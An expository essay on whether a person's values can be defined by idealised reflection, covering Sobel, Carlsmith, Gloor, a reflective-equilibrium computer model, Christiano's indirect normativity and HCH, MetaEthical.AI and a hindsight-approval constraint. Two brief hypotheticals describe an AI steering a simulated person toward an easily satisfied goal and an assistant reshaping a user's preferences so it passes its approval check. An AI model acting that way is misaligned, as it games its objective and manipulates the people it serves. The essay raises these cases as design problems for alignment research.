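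Sobel's main answer is that idealising aims at an independent truth about the options, not about their value. There is a fact about how pistachio ice cream would taste to the doctor, and the tester's precautions help her experience it accurately, even if there is no prior fact about which flavour is best for her. The test can even be double-blind, so that nobody can push it towards a preferred answer. Likewise, there is a fact about what ten years at the clinic would be like. Sobel, borrowing a phrase from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, says the doctor needs a "perfect forecast" of it, emotional as well as intellectual.

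According to Sobel, a subjectivist has reason to care about this forecast because a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the real thing. The woman wants to marry her sweetheart as she imagines him. If accurate information would end that desire, she does not really want to marry the man who exists. People often say this themselves when something disappoints them. An informed desire is more truly a desire for its object, so a subjectivist can give it authority without first deciding which objects are good.

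Enoch also argues that subjectivists should favour actual desires because the appeal of their theory is that a person's good must engage her as she is. Sobel replies that people seldom feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. For example, a visitor who asks the locals where to eat doesn't worry that their answers will give her desires that are not her own. This is convincing for restaurants, but a recommendation changes the visitor very little, and Rosati was worried about an adviser whom full information had changed almost beyond recognition.

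Enoch defended his position against Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel says that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it cannot deliver a perfect forecast, but he had argued in 1994 that nobody could have a perfect forecast of all the lives open to them. He acknowledges the difficulty and still thinks that informed-desire accounts are the most plausible available. He could consistently say that a better forecast gives a desire more authority, even if no forecast is perfect. That would justify deferring to a better-informed doctor, but it would not show that any version of a person is informed enough to define that person's good.

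The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealisation have both overlooked how different its roles can be. Sobel's defence, for example, supports only the part of idealising that improves a person's picture of her options. It explains why the doctor should know about November in the village before she decides to live there, but not why her adviser should be calm, consistent or strong-willed. She might have an accurate forecast of all three jobs and still have circular preferences among them. She also already knows what an hour of videos is like, so a subjectivist who gives authority to the choice she would make when rested needs some other reason for doing so.

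## Is "reflection" too vague to define anyone's values?

Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Yudkowsky all ask what a person would want on reflection, but each describes a different kind of reflection, and most people who use the word don't say what kind they mean. An AI told to serve the doctor's values "on reflection" would first have to know which kind of reflection to imagine her doing.

### A feel-good word

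The AI researcher Matthew Barnett complained in an online discussion that "reflection" was a "vacuous feel-good word" with no shared meaning. He had been talking to people who hoped humanity would reflect for a very long time before colonising the stars, and he partly agreed with them. He did not object to reflection that gets the facts right, since it helps people get what they want, or to comparing two outcomes in detail and deciding which is better. His doubts were about broader questions, such as whether we really value happiness or should really worry about animal suffering. He had heard people say they would trust a procedure to extrapolate their values as long as it did not deceive them or serve an ulterior motive, but he could not see what else such procedures would have in common. He expected that someone would eventually have to make an arbitrary choice about how to extrapolate,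 and that no choice would be the right one.

The doctor already does plenty of the reflection Barnett accepts. She can find out how many nights a month the clinic would have her on call and compare a year there with a year at the hospital. Barnett would be more suspicious if she began to wonder whether happiness matters as much to her as she has always assumed. She can't answer that question with facts about either job, and it is hard to say how she should answer it.

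A reader agreed that vague promises of reflection are useless, and compared them to saying "I should really exercise more" without ever doing it. But the reader thought people can make progress on vague topics if they spend enough time and energy on them. They work through their experiences, read relevant books and talk to intelligent people, and sometimes reach conclusions that change how they live. Someone might decide that a life of purpose matters more to him than a happy one. The reader had no idea how to formalise this process so that an AI could carry it out in a canonical way.

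"Exercise" is a loose word too, but someone who takes up running can check her times to see whether it works. Someone who comes to value purpose over happiness has no similar way to check whether the change is an improvement. The reader was surely right that reflection affects people, but Barnett wanted to know whether one way of reflecting has a better claim than the others to reveal what a person values.

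### Why so much depends on the procedure

Subjectivists who idealise hold that reflection itself makes things valuable to the doctor, so they can't defend a procedure as the most reliable way to discover her values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the difficulty as "map-making with no territory". If the conclusion of an inquiry determines what matters, it is unclear what the inquirer has to get right along the way.

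Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot that maximises paperclips. If Clippy's programmers wrote this goal into one slot in its memory, engineers could make Clippy far more intelligent and then check that the goal in the slot was unchanged. They could also read the slot to find out what Clippy would want on reflection. People have no such slot. The doctor's beliefs, habits and wishes are tangled together, and idealisation is supposed to turn them into a coherent set of values. Those values don't exist until idealisation has finished, so nobody can choose an idealisation procedure by checking that it leaves them unchanged.

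The procedure might also change her enormously. Most accounts of idealised reflection ask for full information, and Carlsmith thinks a being that had it would resemble a god. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him his ideal world, which is full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complex patterns and compute something no human could understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz, but probably not conscious. The ordinary Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a ridiculously serious mistake.

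Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced him. But with enough rewiring of his brain, he would also agree with a being that wanted only to eat bricks. He can't reject the brick-eater for having the wrong values unless he already has a reason to prefer one procedure to another. In a more ordinary example, he imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether reading it counts as becoming informed or is closer to brainwashing, and predicting that she would be glad to have read it doesn't settle the question.

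### Where could the right procedure come from?

The choice of reflection procedure might be based on something independent of the person, on attitudes she has now, or on attitudes she would have after reflecting. Carlsmith finds problems with all three options.

Full information is the most attractive candidate for a procedure that doesn't need the doctor's endorsement. Once she knows everything, no discovery could give her a reason to reconsider. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this argument. But if she can't work out how to weigh tonight's relief against tomorrow's regret from what she knows now, she may not be able to with perfect knowledge either. He also wonders why a fully informed mind should have authority over the creature it started from. For example, someone deciding whether to put down an old dog would not ask what the dog would want if it had a vastly larger brain.

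Adding detail to the procedure tends to bring in someone's values. In reflective equilibrium, for example, a person adjusts her general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. The doctor might believe that she should work wherever she does the most good, and also that it would be wrong to leave a dying patient for a busier hospital. She could give up either belief or add an exception to the principle, and her choice will depend partly on how much she values simple principles. A scientist can defend simplicity if simple theories have tended to be accurate, but the doctor has no independently correct answers to check her principles against. She faces the same problem if she tries to remove her biases, because without a correct answer it's hard to say which of her tendencies are biases.

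Perhaps a person's own attitudes can settle which kind of reflection counts. Suppose a woman trusts her judgment more after a night's sleep than after a night shift. Her rested judgment then decides, because she wants it to. But her views about how to reflect may conflict as much as her views about jobs. She may trust long talks with her sister on some days and solitary walks on others, and her choice between them may depend on the weather. Telling her to use the procedure she favours would then not help, because she would first need a procedure for choosing between them.

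This approach also gives her opinions about reflection special authority. Suppose she wants a colleague to fail and wishes she did not want that. Many people would say that her ideal self lacks the spite, but both attitudes are desires, and it isn't obvious why a desire about a desire should take priority. If her present opinions settled how she should reflect, she also could not be wrong about it. In practice, people reconsider a method when they dislike where it leads. If a method she trusted led her to conclude that she should stop caring about her sister, she might reasonably keep caring and drop the method.

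Defining the right procedure as the one the doctor would choose if she had reflected properly is circular, because "properly" would have to mean "by the right procedure". One could instead require only that the person a procedure produces would choose that procedure again, but far too many procedures would pass this test. For example, anyone able to brainwash the doctor into caring only about paperclips could probably also make her grateful for the brainwashing.

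Defining a person's values by a mixture of her actual and idealised attitudes raises the question of when reflection should stop. Suppose someone tells Carlsmith that his values are whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies spending a thousand years checking each step. He asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or someone to check the checkers. A real person stops thinking when more thought isn't worth the time and effort. Hypothetical reflection takes neither, so that reason for stopping disappears.

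A reader of Carlsmith's argument suggested taking small steps, with the person approving each one before taking it. The doctor might first rest for a month, then let her rested self decide what to read, and her better-read self decide whom to talk to. Carlsmith found this reasonable. It avoids both brainwashing and galaxy-sized brains, at least for a while. But the reader expected it to stop helping after the obvious improvements, because later steps might each favour a different side of her. The reader therefore accepted idealised judgement as a useful rule of thumb for what is good, but not as a definition.

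### Naming an environment and a strategy

One way to make "reflection" less vague is to specify what the person would do. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor divides a reflection procedure into an environment, which determines the person's options, and a strategy, which is how the person uses them.

Gloor's favourite environment is a comfortable place designed for thinking, such as a mansion on a lake. An extremely intelligent AI adviser answers the person's questions and tries to stay neutral about values. It can run experiments on simulated copies of her. A copy might read the same philosophers in a different order, grow up in a poorer family, or experience emotions the original has never had. The copies write up what they have learned, and she may let one of them make the final decision. Whoever decides must specify her values precisely to the adviser.

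Other environments would leave her less freedom. Gloor imagines one in which an AI writes a series of yes-or-no questions, and each set of answers corresponds to a type of values, as in a personality quiz. He thinks many people would refuse to use it because they would not understand the process well enough to control the outcome. But a designer could reliably prevent it from producing fanatics.

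Strategies for reflection range from conservative to open-minded. A conservative reflector protects some of her opinions from change, and Gloor calls these convictions. The doctor might reflect on everything except whether her sister matters. An open-minded reflector tries to learn as much as she can before committing to anything. Gloor advises most people against either extreme. Someone who protects every opinion gains nothing by reflecting, and someone who protects none can't finish, because reaching an answer requires her to start holding on to some conclusions. If there were objective moral truths, an open-minded reflector could commit once she recognised them, but Gloor thinks there probably aren't any, and that no moment to commit is right for everybody.

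His scheme answers much of the complaint that "reflection" is an empty word. "What the doctor would specify after ten years by the lake, protecting only her concern for her sister" is far more definite than "her values on reflection", and Paul Christiano's formal proposals are more definite still. But Gloor largely agrees with Barnett that someone must make what Gloor calls judgement calls, which are choices for which no neutral standard exists.

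### Purpose or happiness

Suppose the doctor wants to know whether purpose or happiness matters more to her. The clinic gives her purpose, but she would be happier in an easy job by the sea. Two designers might each offer her a different, reasonable-sounding procedure for reflecting on the question.

| Judgement call | House by the lake | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| Company | An AI adviser | Her sister and colleagues |
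| The outside world | On pause | Patients still need her |
| Order of arguments | Happiness first | Purpose first |
| Permitted changes to her mind | More intense pleasures | More stamina for night calls |
| Stopping rule | When she feels sure | After twelve months |
| An answer she might well give | Happiness | Purpose |

Years alone by the lake might make the doctor lonely, while living with her sister might make her more sympathetic to her sister's values. Gloor also discusses the researcher Wei Dai's suggestion that people's thinking is closely tied to competition, including the need to seem intelligent or loyal. Away from her colleagues, the doctor might think more honestly about whether she only wants to look dedicated, but she might also adopt values that could never motivate her in ordinary life.

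Pausing the outside world removes another influence. People often commit themselves to a cause because they feel desperate about a problem that nobody else is solving. By the lake, no patient is waiting, and a life of service might seem to the doctor like one pleasant project among others. It's unclear whether the pause would free her from pressure or hide something she cares about.

The order of arguments can matter even if she hears all of them. Gloor mentions a model in which people become more attached to their principles each time they make them fit what they know. In a simple version, the doctor starts by giving purpose and happiness 5 points each. One argument is worth 2 points to purpose and another is worth 2 to happiness, but once she favours one value, she gives arguments for the other only half their weight. If she hears the case for purpose first, purpose rises to 7 and happiness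 only to 6. In the reverse order, happiness wins 7 to 6. She could have one copy of herself hear the arguments in each order, but the copies would disagree, and she would need a rule for combining their answers. If she heard both arguments before favouring either value, the values would tie at 7.

Changes to her mind are harder to judge because they would change the person doing the judging. More stamina would make the clinic's night calls less of a burden, and more intense pleasures would make the job by the sea more tempting. Before accepting either change, she would have to ask whether she would still trust the person she became. The rule for when to stop reflecting could also decide the outcome. Suppose she leans towards purpose every winter, when her patients are ill, and towards happiness every summer. If the procedure ended when she first felt sure, the result might depend only on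 the season.

Gloor separates these judgement calls from pitfalls, which a good design could avoid, at least in theory. The doctor might break down because the house is so strange, or choose some values at random to get the process over with. She might begin an experiment to compare different pleasures and continue for centuries because she enjoys it. Her simulated copies might refuse to cooperate. Better engineering could reduce all these risks, but it couldn't make the environment neutral, since the doctor has to reflect either alone or with other people, and has to hear one argument before the others.

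### Vagueness and disagreement

The table shows how two procedures could give different answers, but they might still agree. A doctor who cared overwhelmingly about her patients might choose purpose by the lake as well. The claim that nobody has determinate values on reflection needs much more support than the vagueness of the word "reflection".

People mean various things by "reflection", but its vagueness need not make it useless for defining someone's values. Carlsmith points out that some people really are bald, although nobody can say exactly who qualifies. Similarly, an assistant can suggest that a doctor think again before sending an angry email, without a theory of what thinking again involves.

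People can also make the idea more precise in several ways. Brandt and Lewis did so differently, and Gloor's scheme produces a separate procedure for each combination of settings. The five judgement calls in the table, with two options each, already give 32 procedures. But the choice between them would be harmless if they all gave the same answer.

The serious threat to idealised values is that reasonable procedures for reflection might give different answers about things that matter. Nobody has run any of these procedures, so the evidence is indirect. Carlsmith observes that people's values often depend on accidents. In his example, a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, and moves with her to Delaware for her medical residency. Soon he is reading Seneca and spending his time with libertarians. Gloor notes that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can,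 have moral views that cluster by place and reflect what they read first.

These examples show that partial reflection depends on circumstances. They are weaker evidence about someone who had centuries to think and could read everything. Clusters might also form because people move to be near others who already agree with them. When a reader pressed Carlsmith about this, he called it an empirical question and guessed that a person's conclusions would be fairly sensitive to where she started.

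Even then, the disagreement might be limited. Carlsmith doubts that any remotely plausible idealised version of him would want to eat bricks or torture cats, so he can call doing either a mistake for him without knowing which version has the final say. Suppose an AI could simulate the doctor's reflection under all 32 combinations. She keeps her sister's messages in every simulation, gives up strangers' videos in 30, and ranks purpose above happiness in 17. The AI would have good grounds for protecting the messages and fairly good grounds for offering to hide the videos, but it would have learned little about which job to recommend. The results would also depend on which procedures the designers had included. This matters more for the job than for the messages, because three extra procedures could reverse the majority for purpose.

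### Under-defined values

Gloor calls a person's values under-defined if the full facts about her beliefs and psychology do not determine a single set of values. If the doctor's values were under-defined and an AI found a 17–15 split, no further fact about her would settle whether purpose or happiness was the right answer.

Gloor doesn't regard this as a defect in itself. Often the open questions would make no difference to what the person does, and someone who knows that her reflection may end without a clear answer can reasonably accept that outcome. He sees a problem when she would have reflected differently if she had understood her situation. The doctor might avoid forming a view about purpose because she assumes that a correct answer exists and will become obvious later. If she learned there might be no such answer, she might want to start making up her mind now.

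He compares moral ideals with athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter are both fit, and studying fitness for longer would not show which of them has the ideal body. An athlete who discovers this may find every choice arbitrary, or she may keep training for marathons as happily as before. Likewise, the doctor could keep putting her patients first while accepting that an equally thoughtful version of her would have chosen the sea. The comparison is less comforting if someone else has to act for the doctor. A coach can ask the athlete which race she wants to run, but an AI that optimised the doctor's life from a model of her would itself have to choose between her patients and the sea.

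### Is it a mistake to defer to reflection?

Some critics think an AI should not aim at idealised values. One sceptic, in another online discussion, gave the example of wanting to keep enough money in the bank to live comfortably. A rational argument might eventually persuade the sceptic that someone else would make better use of the money, but the sceptic doesn't want to part with it now. The sceptic held that acting on a person's intent means respecting that wish, whether or not it would survive reflection. The sceptic also doubted that values on reflection are a coherent concept, because every experience slightly changes a person's brain, and small differences in the order of events might lead to a different person.

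This would protect the doctor from an AI that claimed to know where her reasoning would end. But her present wishes conflict too, since she wants to read when at lunch and to scroll when in bed. Another participant in the discussion accepted that there is no canonical way to identify human values, but replied that any AI making long-term plans for people still has to interpret those values somehow. Developers who try to avoid choosing an interpretation will end up with one they have not examined.

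Gloor thinks a common argument for deferring works only for someone who has no firm views yet. According to the argument, if all good procedures lead to the same answer, the doctor gains by following them, and if they don't, no answer is better than another, so she has nothing to lose. But if she is already convinced that she wants to devote her life to her patients, a procedure with partly arbitrary settings might take that conviction away, which would be a loss by her present standards.

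How far the doctor should defer therefore depends partly on how likely she is to learn something that would change how she thinks. Gloor believes there is often a significant chance of this, since many intelligent and otherwise decent people in the past failed to recognise the moral catastrophes of their own time. People can make mistakes by forming convictions early, but they can also make mistakes while reflecting. The doctor probably knows better whether her patients matter to her than how to design a series of experiments on simulated copies of herself.

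Carlsmith objects that complete deference may never produce a decision. Suppose the doctor believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, she asks herself whether to stay at the clinic. Her rule is now to do whatever she would do in her current situation, but that is what she is trying to decide. At some point she has to choose without looking for an answer to copy. Gloor similarly concludes that people must create their values to some extent, although much of what they learn along the way is discovery.

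This brings the view closer to existentialism, as Carlsmith says, and to Chang's idea that people can give themselves reasons by committing to an option. It also lets a person reject her idealised self even if every procedure would produce the same one. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks his friend would not have to accept such a self's authority. The prediction would be one more fact about him, and he would have to decide how to respond to it.

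Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out what makes such a decision more than an arbitrary pick, though he notes that people who choose this way are not indifferent, as they would be between two identical bales of hay. One reader questioned whether the choice needs to avoid being arbitrary. People start with desires and instincts they never chose, and the reader thought that at some level it no longer makes sense to call these correct, just as it would be odd to call someone's taste in food infallible.

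In a passage that Gloor quotes, Carlsmith keeps two modest claims from the original view. People can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how much authority to give to what a hypothetical self concludes. Carlsmith likes to consult an imaginary ghost that can travel anywhere and has unlimited patience, but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts it partly because he can understand it, and he trusts it less as he imagines it building civilisations and becoming more alien. An AI could advise the doctor in the same spirit, for example by telling her that most of her simulated selves were glad they stayed at the clinic and explaining why. If she understood this and left anyway, the AI could still think she would regret it, but it could not cite the simulations as proof that she had mistaken her own values.

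## Can reflection be written as a procedure that a machine could run?

People can discuss how the doctor might reflect in a house by a lake without settling every detail, but to run that reflection on a computer, someone would have to specify exactly what the input is, what happens at each step and what counts as the answer. Philosophers and AI researchers have made a few serious attempts to do this. Only one has produced results on a computer, and its input was a set of seven sentences rather than a person.

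### Fitting principles and judgements together

Reflective equilibrium is a good candidate for a formal procedure because philosophers describe it as a series of adjustments between a person's principles and her judgements (for example, Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025, *Reflective equilibrium*). *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a computer model of this process.

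The model starts with a fixed list of sentences, their negations, and a record of which sentences imply which. The person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles, and its content is everything they imply, including the principles themselves. Her commitments, unlike her theory, may contain contradictions she hasn't noticed.

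The main example uses seven abstract sentences, which could stand for the doctor's views about her work. Two of them are principles:

- Service: she should work where people need her most. This implies that she should see patients whom other doctors turn away, answer night calls and keep the same patients for years. It also implies that she should not take summers off.
- Enjoyment: she should do the work that makes her life most pleasant. This implies that she should keep the same patients for years, take summers off and live by the sea. It also implies that she should not answer night calls.

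The other five sentences are the particular judgements that the doctor should see difficult patients, answer night calls, keep her patients for years, take summers off and live by the sea. She starts by accepting all five and neither principle. Each principle would explain three of her judgements, contradict one and have no bearing on the remaining one.

The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures. Account (A) measures how well the theory matches her commitments, systematicity (S) how much it explains with few principles, and faithfulness (F) how far she has kept her initial commitments:

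A = 1 − (a/7)²

S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)²

F = 1 − (f/7)²

Here a increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that she doesn't accept. The theory has p principles and c sentences in its content, and f is the number of initial commitments she has reversed or dropped. Beisbart and colleagues combine the measures into one score:

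Z = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.1F

The computer first holds her commitments fixed and finds the theory with the highest score. It then holds that theory fixed and finds the commitments with the highest score. It repeats these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change, and breaks ties at random. One possible run for the doctor goes as follows.

| Step | What the doctor changes | Score |
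|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts service and living by the sea as her principles | 0.970 |
| 2 | Accepts everything they imply, and so gives up summers off | 0.987 |
| 3 | Stops treating living by the sea as a principle | 0.991 |
| 4 | Drops the view that she should live by the sea | 0.992 |

At the end, her principle implies exactly what she accepts, which Beisbart and colleagues call a full reflective equilibrium. But another pair of principles, enjoyment and seeing difficult patients, would have scored just as well at step 1. If the computer had picked that pair, she would have ended up with enjoyment as her only principle, rejected night calls and dropped her view about difficult patients. That result also scores 0.992. The procedure gives "on reflection" a completely precise meaning, but whether the doctor ends up valuing service or enjoyment depends on a random draw.

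The tie depends on her starting views. If she had begun by thinking that she should not take summers off, service would have been the only best result. The outcome also depends on the weights. Beisbart and colleagues found that their results hold for a range of weights, but the ones they chose are close to an edge of that range. If faithfulness counted for 0.12 instead of 0.10, and systematicity for 0.53, the doctor in the table would stop at step 3 and keep her view about the sea, although her principle does not explain it. It's hard to think of a fact about her that would justify choosing 0.10 over 0.12.

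### What the simulations show

Beisbart and colleagues prove that no step lowers the score and that the process always stops. They also ran it from 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95% of the runs it ended in a state with the highest possible score, and 75% of those were full equilibria. In another 500 runs, they used the starting points from their examples and randomly varied the weights, and the figures were 88% and 65%.

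These results show that the step-by-step process usually finds a best state, but not that there is only one. Both of the doctor's possible endings would count as successes. Beisbart and colleagues leave open when the best state is unique, and say that their model could be used to measure how often it is not. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) gives some reason to doubt uniqueness. Every agent in its simulations reaches an equilibrium, but a community rarely converges on a small number of them. Those agents represent different people. Copies of the doctor would have more in common, so they might agree more often, but the doctor's example shows that even identical starting points don't guarantee agreement.

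The model also separates the goal of reflection from the process of reaching it, which descriptions of reflective equilibrium tend to treat as one. If the score defines what the doctor should conclude, the alternating steps are only a way of searching for that conclusion, and programmers could replace them with a better search. If the steps justify her conclusion, it might be justified even when different steps would have led to a higher-scoring one. Beisbart and colleagues mostly take the first view, which implies that the doctor has two equally good sets of values and that the random draw only hides this.

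The model leaves out much of what people do when they reflect. The list of sentences never changes, so the doctor could not discover that half her time on the phone goes to her sister unless somebody had already put that sentence on the list. The model also counts all her commitments equally, although she presumably cares more about her patients than about the sea. Beisbart and colleagues say they could easily add weights, but someone would then have to supply them.

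The calculation would also become impossible with a realistic number of sentences. The doctor can accept, reject or take no view on each one, so seven sentences give 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets of commitments, and a hundred give about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A practical version would need shortcuts, such as changing one commitment at a time, and these might give different results.

### A simulated person with centuries to think

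Another approach is to let a simulated person work out how to reflect, as Christiano (2012) proposed in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things.

The definition begins with a mathematical model of one person's brain and places this simulated person in an imaginary environment with vast amounts of time and computing power. She can study philosophy, run experiments or build tools to help her think, and she eventually specifies a utility function. The AI's goal is to maximise that function, whatever it turns out to be.

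This goal is definite even if nobody can run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares it to defining n as the number of primes below an enormous number. That number has a definite value even if no computer could count the primes. An AI could still make reasonable guesses about what the simulated doctor would decide. Without simulating any of her reflection, it could be fairly sure that she would not want her patients to suffer for no reason. It would be much less sure what she would decide about service and enjoyment.

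Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

Critics often complain that Christiano formalised how to delegate the problem without solving it. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* argues that his procedure leaves all the hard work to the simulated people, and that researchers should instead identify how humans make decisions and idealise that process by its own standards. Christiano's reason for delegating was practical. If powerful AI might arrive soon, people could concentrate on avoiding disaster and leave the philosophy to the simulated people, who would have more time. This is a good reason to use the procedure in an emergency, but it does not show that the result would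 be what the person really values.

The designers would still have to make many choices. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers whether the simulated person should get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at thinking, but it may also help them sympathise with others who suffer. The essay's author thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a sofa, and someone else would need different surroundings. It's also unclear how long the simulation should last. The doctor might favour service after a hundred years and enjoyment after a thousand, so a designer who chose either limit for convenience would be choosing between service and enjoyment for her.

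Readers of the proposal raised other difficulties. The simulated person must be capable enough to make good use of her resources, and nobody knows how capable that is. The AI might also gain some influence over its own goal. If the simulated doctor tried to predict what the AI would do with each possible utility function, the AI's behaviour would affect which one she chose, and it might have an incentive to make her choose one that is easy to satisfy. One suggested precaution was to give the simulation no input from the AI. But the doctor might want to know how the AI would interpret her words before committing to them.

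### A person who consults copies of herself

Christiano later described another way to define a person's considered judgement, called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers her follow-up questions exactly as she would if she had the same machine. In effect, she consults copies of herself, and each copy can consult further copies.

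Suppose the doctor has one hour to decide whether service matters more to her than enjoyment. She asks one copy to list the times when she was proudest of her work, another to look for signs that she only wants people to admire her, and eight more to examine other parts of the question. If each copy also has an hour and can consult ten others, the doctor and four levels of copies do 11,111 hours of thinking in total. That is more than five years of full-time work, although no one spends more than an hour on it. The definition needs some limit of this kind, since otherwise the chain of copies might never end.

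HCH gives the doctor much less opportunity to go mad or turn into someone else than centuries of simulated life would, because each copy starts as the doctor she is today. But starting afresh each time may also prevent the kind of reflection she needs. A copy can read another copy's report on ten years in a village practice, but it can't grow used to the village in an hour. If some of her values take years of experience to form, splitting the time among thousands of copies will not produce them.

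The copies also share her blind spots. If she tends to dismiss evidence that she is vain, a copy she asks to look for vanity will tend to dismiss it too. Mistakes can spread from one level to the next, and a copy that comes across a persuasive but bad argument may pass it on to the original. Adding copies helps with random errors but not with errors they all make. The procedure also requires choices, such as how long each copy thinks, how many others it may ask, and whether the doctor is rested or has just finished a night shift when she is copied.

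### Deriving values from a model of the brain

In the MetaEthical.AI project, June Ku tries to extract a person's standards for good reasoning from that person's brain, instead of simulating the whole person and waiting for an answer. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) assumes an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it.

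The AI first looks for a decision algorithm that describes the doctor's brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and rules for choosing. The algorithm's structure must match how processes in her brain cause one another. The AI favours algorithms that describe her behaviour most compactly and interpret her charitably, as someone whose thoughts and actions make sense. It then works out what her thoughts are about. Her simplest thoughts refer only to her own sensations, and she can combine these thoughts into more complicated ones, such as a thought about whatever causes a particular set of sensations.

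The algorithm includes the standards the doctor uses to decide what to value and how to decide. These are preferences about her other preferences. At bedtime she may want to watch videos, but when she asks herself whether to trust that wish, she may apply the standard that wishes she has only when exhausted should count for less. The AI would check this standard against any higher ones she has, then work out what they all imply. According to *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (Ku, 2021), a person's conscious desires don't matter much unless they meet the standards she implicitly relies on when she reflects.

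This deals with part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since the AI has evidence about the doctor's brain as well as her behaviour. Charity would also count against the explanation that she hates reading and always acts against her own wishes. But charity is a normative assumption, and somebody has to decide how much of it to use. An AI that uses too little could treat almost anything she does as a mistake, while one that uses too much would conclude that a woman who spends every evening on her phone must have good reasons. That is close to taking her choices at face value.

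Ku thinks this approach is better than Christiano's because a simulated person would keep all her biases. Over centuries, she might also stagnate, go subtly insane in her strange surroundings, or gradually come to hold different values from the original person's. Ku would rather isolate good reasoning than extrapolate "the entire, contradictory kludgy mess of a human brain". This would be an advantage if the AI could distinguish good reasoning from the rest. But a habit that Ku's AI classed as a bias, such as the doctor's loyalty to her sister when an argument goes against her, might be something the doctor cares about.

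In a comment on the post that shared the talk, a reader objected that people's fundamental standards may leave their moral views largely undetermined, with their surroundings and the status games they play determining the rest. Ku replied that such influences are not a problem because the AI ignores them and follows only correct reasoning. That answers the worry that status games distort people's conclusions, but not that people's standards are incomplete. If nothing in the doctor's standards ranks service above enjoyment, removing every bias will not produce that ranking.

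Another reader doubted that one can read preferences from a brain alone. The same thermostat switch could control a heater or an air conditioner, and nobody can tell what temperature the device is set up to bring about without knowing which one it controls. Ku answered that people can refer to the outside world because of how they reason about the causes of their sensations, so the reference does not depend on the wiring outside their heads. The reader then imagined an intelligence that could predict every particle in the doctor's brain without needing to describe her as wanting anything. To find her preferences, it would need instructions to look for the kind of explanation humans find useful, and those instructions would be another choice by its designers.

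Ku has written the theory as a program, but it needs a complete model of a brain as input, which nobody has. Ku also accepted some gaps in an early version. In the discussion of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a reader pointed out that a ranking of outcomes does not settle whether to take the middle outcome for certain or a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst. Ku agreed that the rankings would have to cover gambles. That version also assumes a way of dividing the world into objects and events. An AI that was wrong about what counts as "the same patient" could follow the rest of the procedure perfectly and still misunderstand why the doctor likes the clinic.

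### Judging events from a later date

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, avoid simulating idealised reflection. They want an AI to improve a person's well-being as far as it can estimate it, but only within certain limits. One limit, which they call reflective endorsement, concerns how the person would feel about events afterwards:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the course of events, including what the AI does, and θ_T is the person's preferences at a later time T. D is how dissatisfied she would be with those events, judged by her preferences at T, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers allow. Roughly, D is high if she would look back and see an easily available alternative she would have liked better.

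Suppose an assistant is considering whether to encourage the doctor to move to the village. It predicts that her dissatisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, would be 6 after six months, when she is bored; 2 after three years, when she knows her patients; and 5 after fifteen years, when she wonders about the career she gave up. With ε set at 3, the assistant may encourage the move if T is three years, but not if T is six months or fifteen years. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on when she is evaluated, and suggest that designers could use a longer period instead of a single date. The average of the three figures is 4.3, which would rule out the move, but giving more weight to the middle years could reverse that.

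Many familiar methods also favour a particular time, but only implicitly, whereas an explicit T at least allows people to argue about the choice. According to an analysis by Micah Carroll and colleagues, summarised by Kanwal and Tran, inverse reinforcement learning favours the preferences people had when they demonstrated a task, training on human feedback favours their judgements after an interaction, and recommender systems favour what engages them in the moment.

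The more serious difficulty is that the AI may have helped produce the preferences it uses as a standard. Suppose an assistant fills the doctor's evenings with videos until she no longer cares about reading. At time T she would be perfectly satisfied, so D would be 0 and the assistant would pass, even if she had not reflected on anything. The formula measures approval in hindsight and does not require her later preferences to be better informed or more carefully considered than her earlier ones.

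Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits. The AI must not reduce the accuracy of the factual beliefs that shape a person's preferences. It must also keep her preferences close to what they would have been under some baseline, with one limit on the difference at each step and another on the total. Suppose the doctor's liking for videos, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be 0.5 without the assistant and is 0.9 with it. The difference of 0.4 might break the limit. But if the designers chose as the baseline an ordinary video app that would have raised her liking to 0.85, the difference would be only 0.05. Kanwal and Tran recognise that a baseline of no intervention can also be wrong for someone with an addiction, who may need help to change.

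Their proposal is a sketch without experiments. They deliberately leave open how to measure dissatisfaction, which events count as open to revision, and how to combine a person's immediate wants with her longer-term values. Even if these were settled, the constraint would only rule out some courses of action, and an AI could not use it to determine which of the remaining ones the doctor would choose on reflection.

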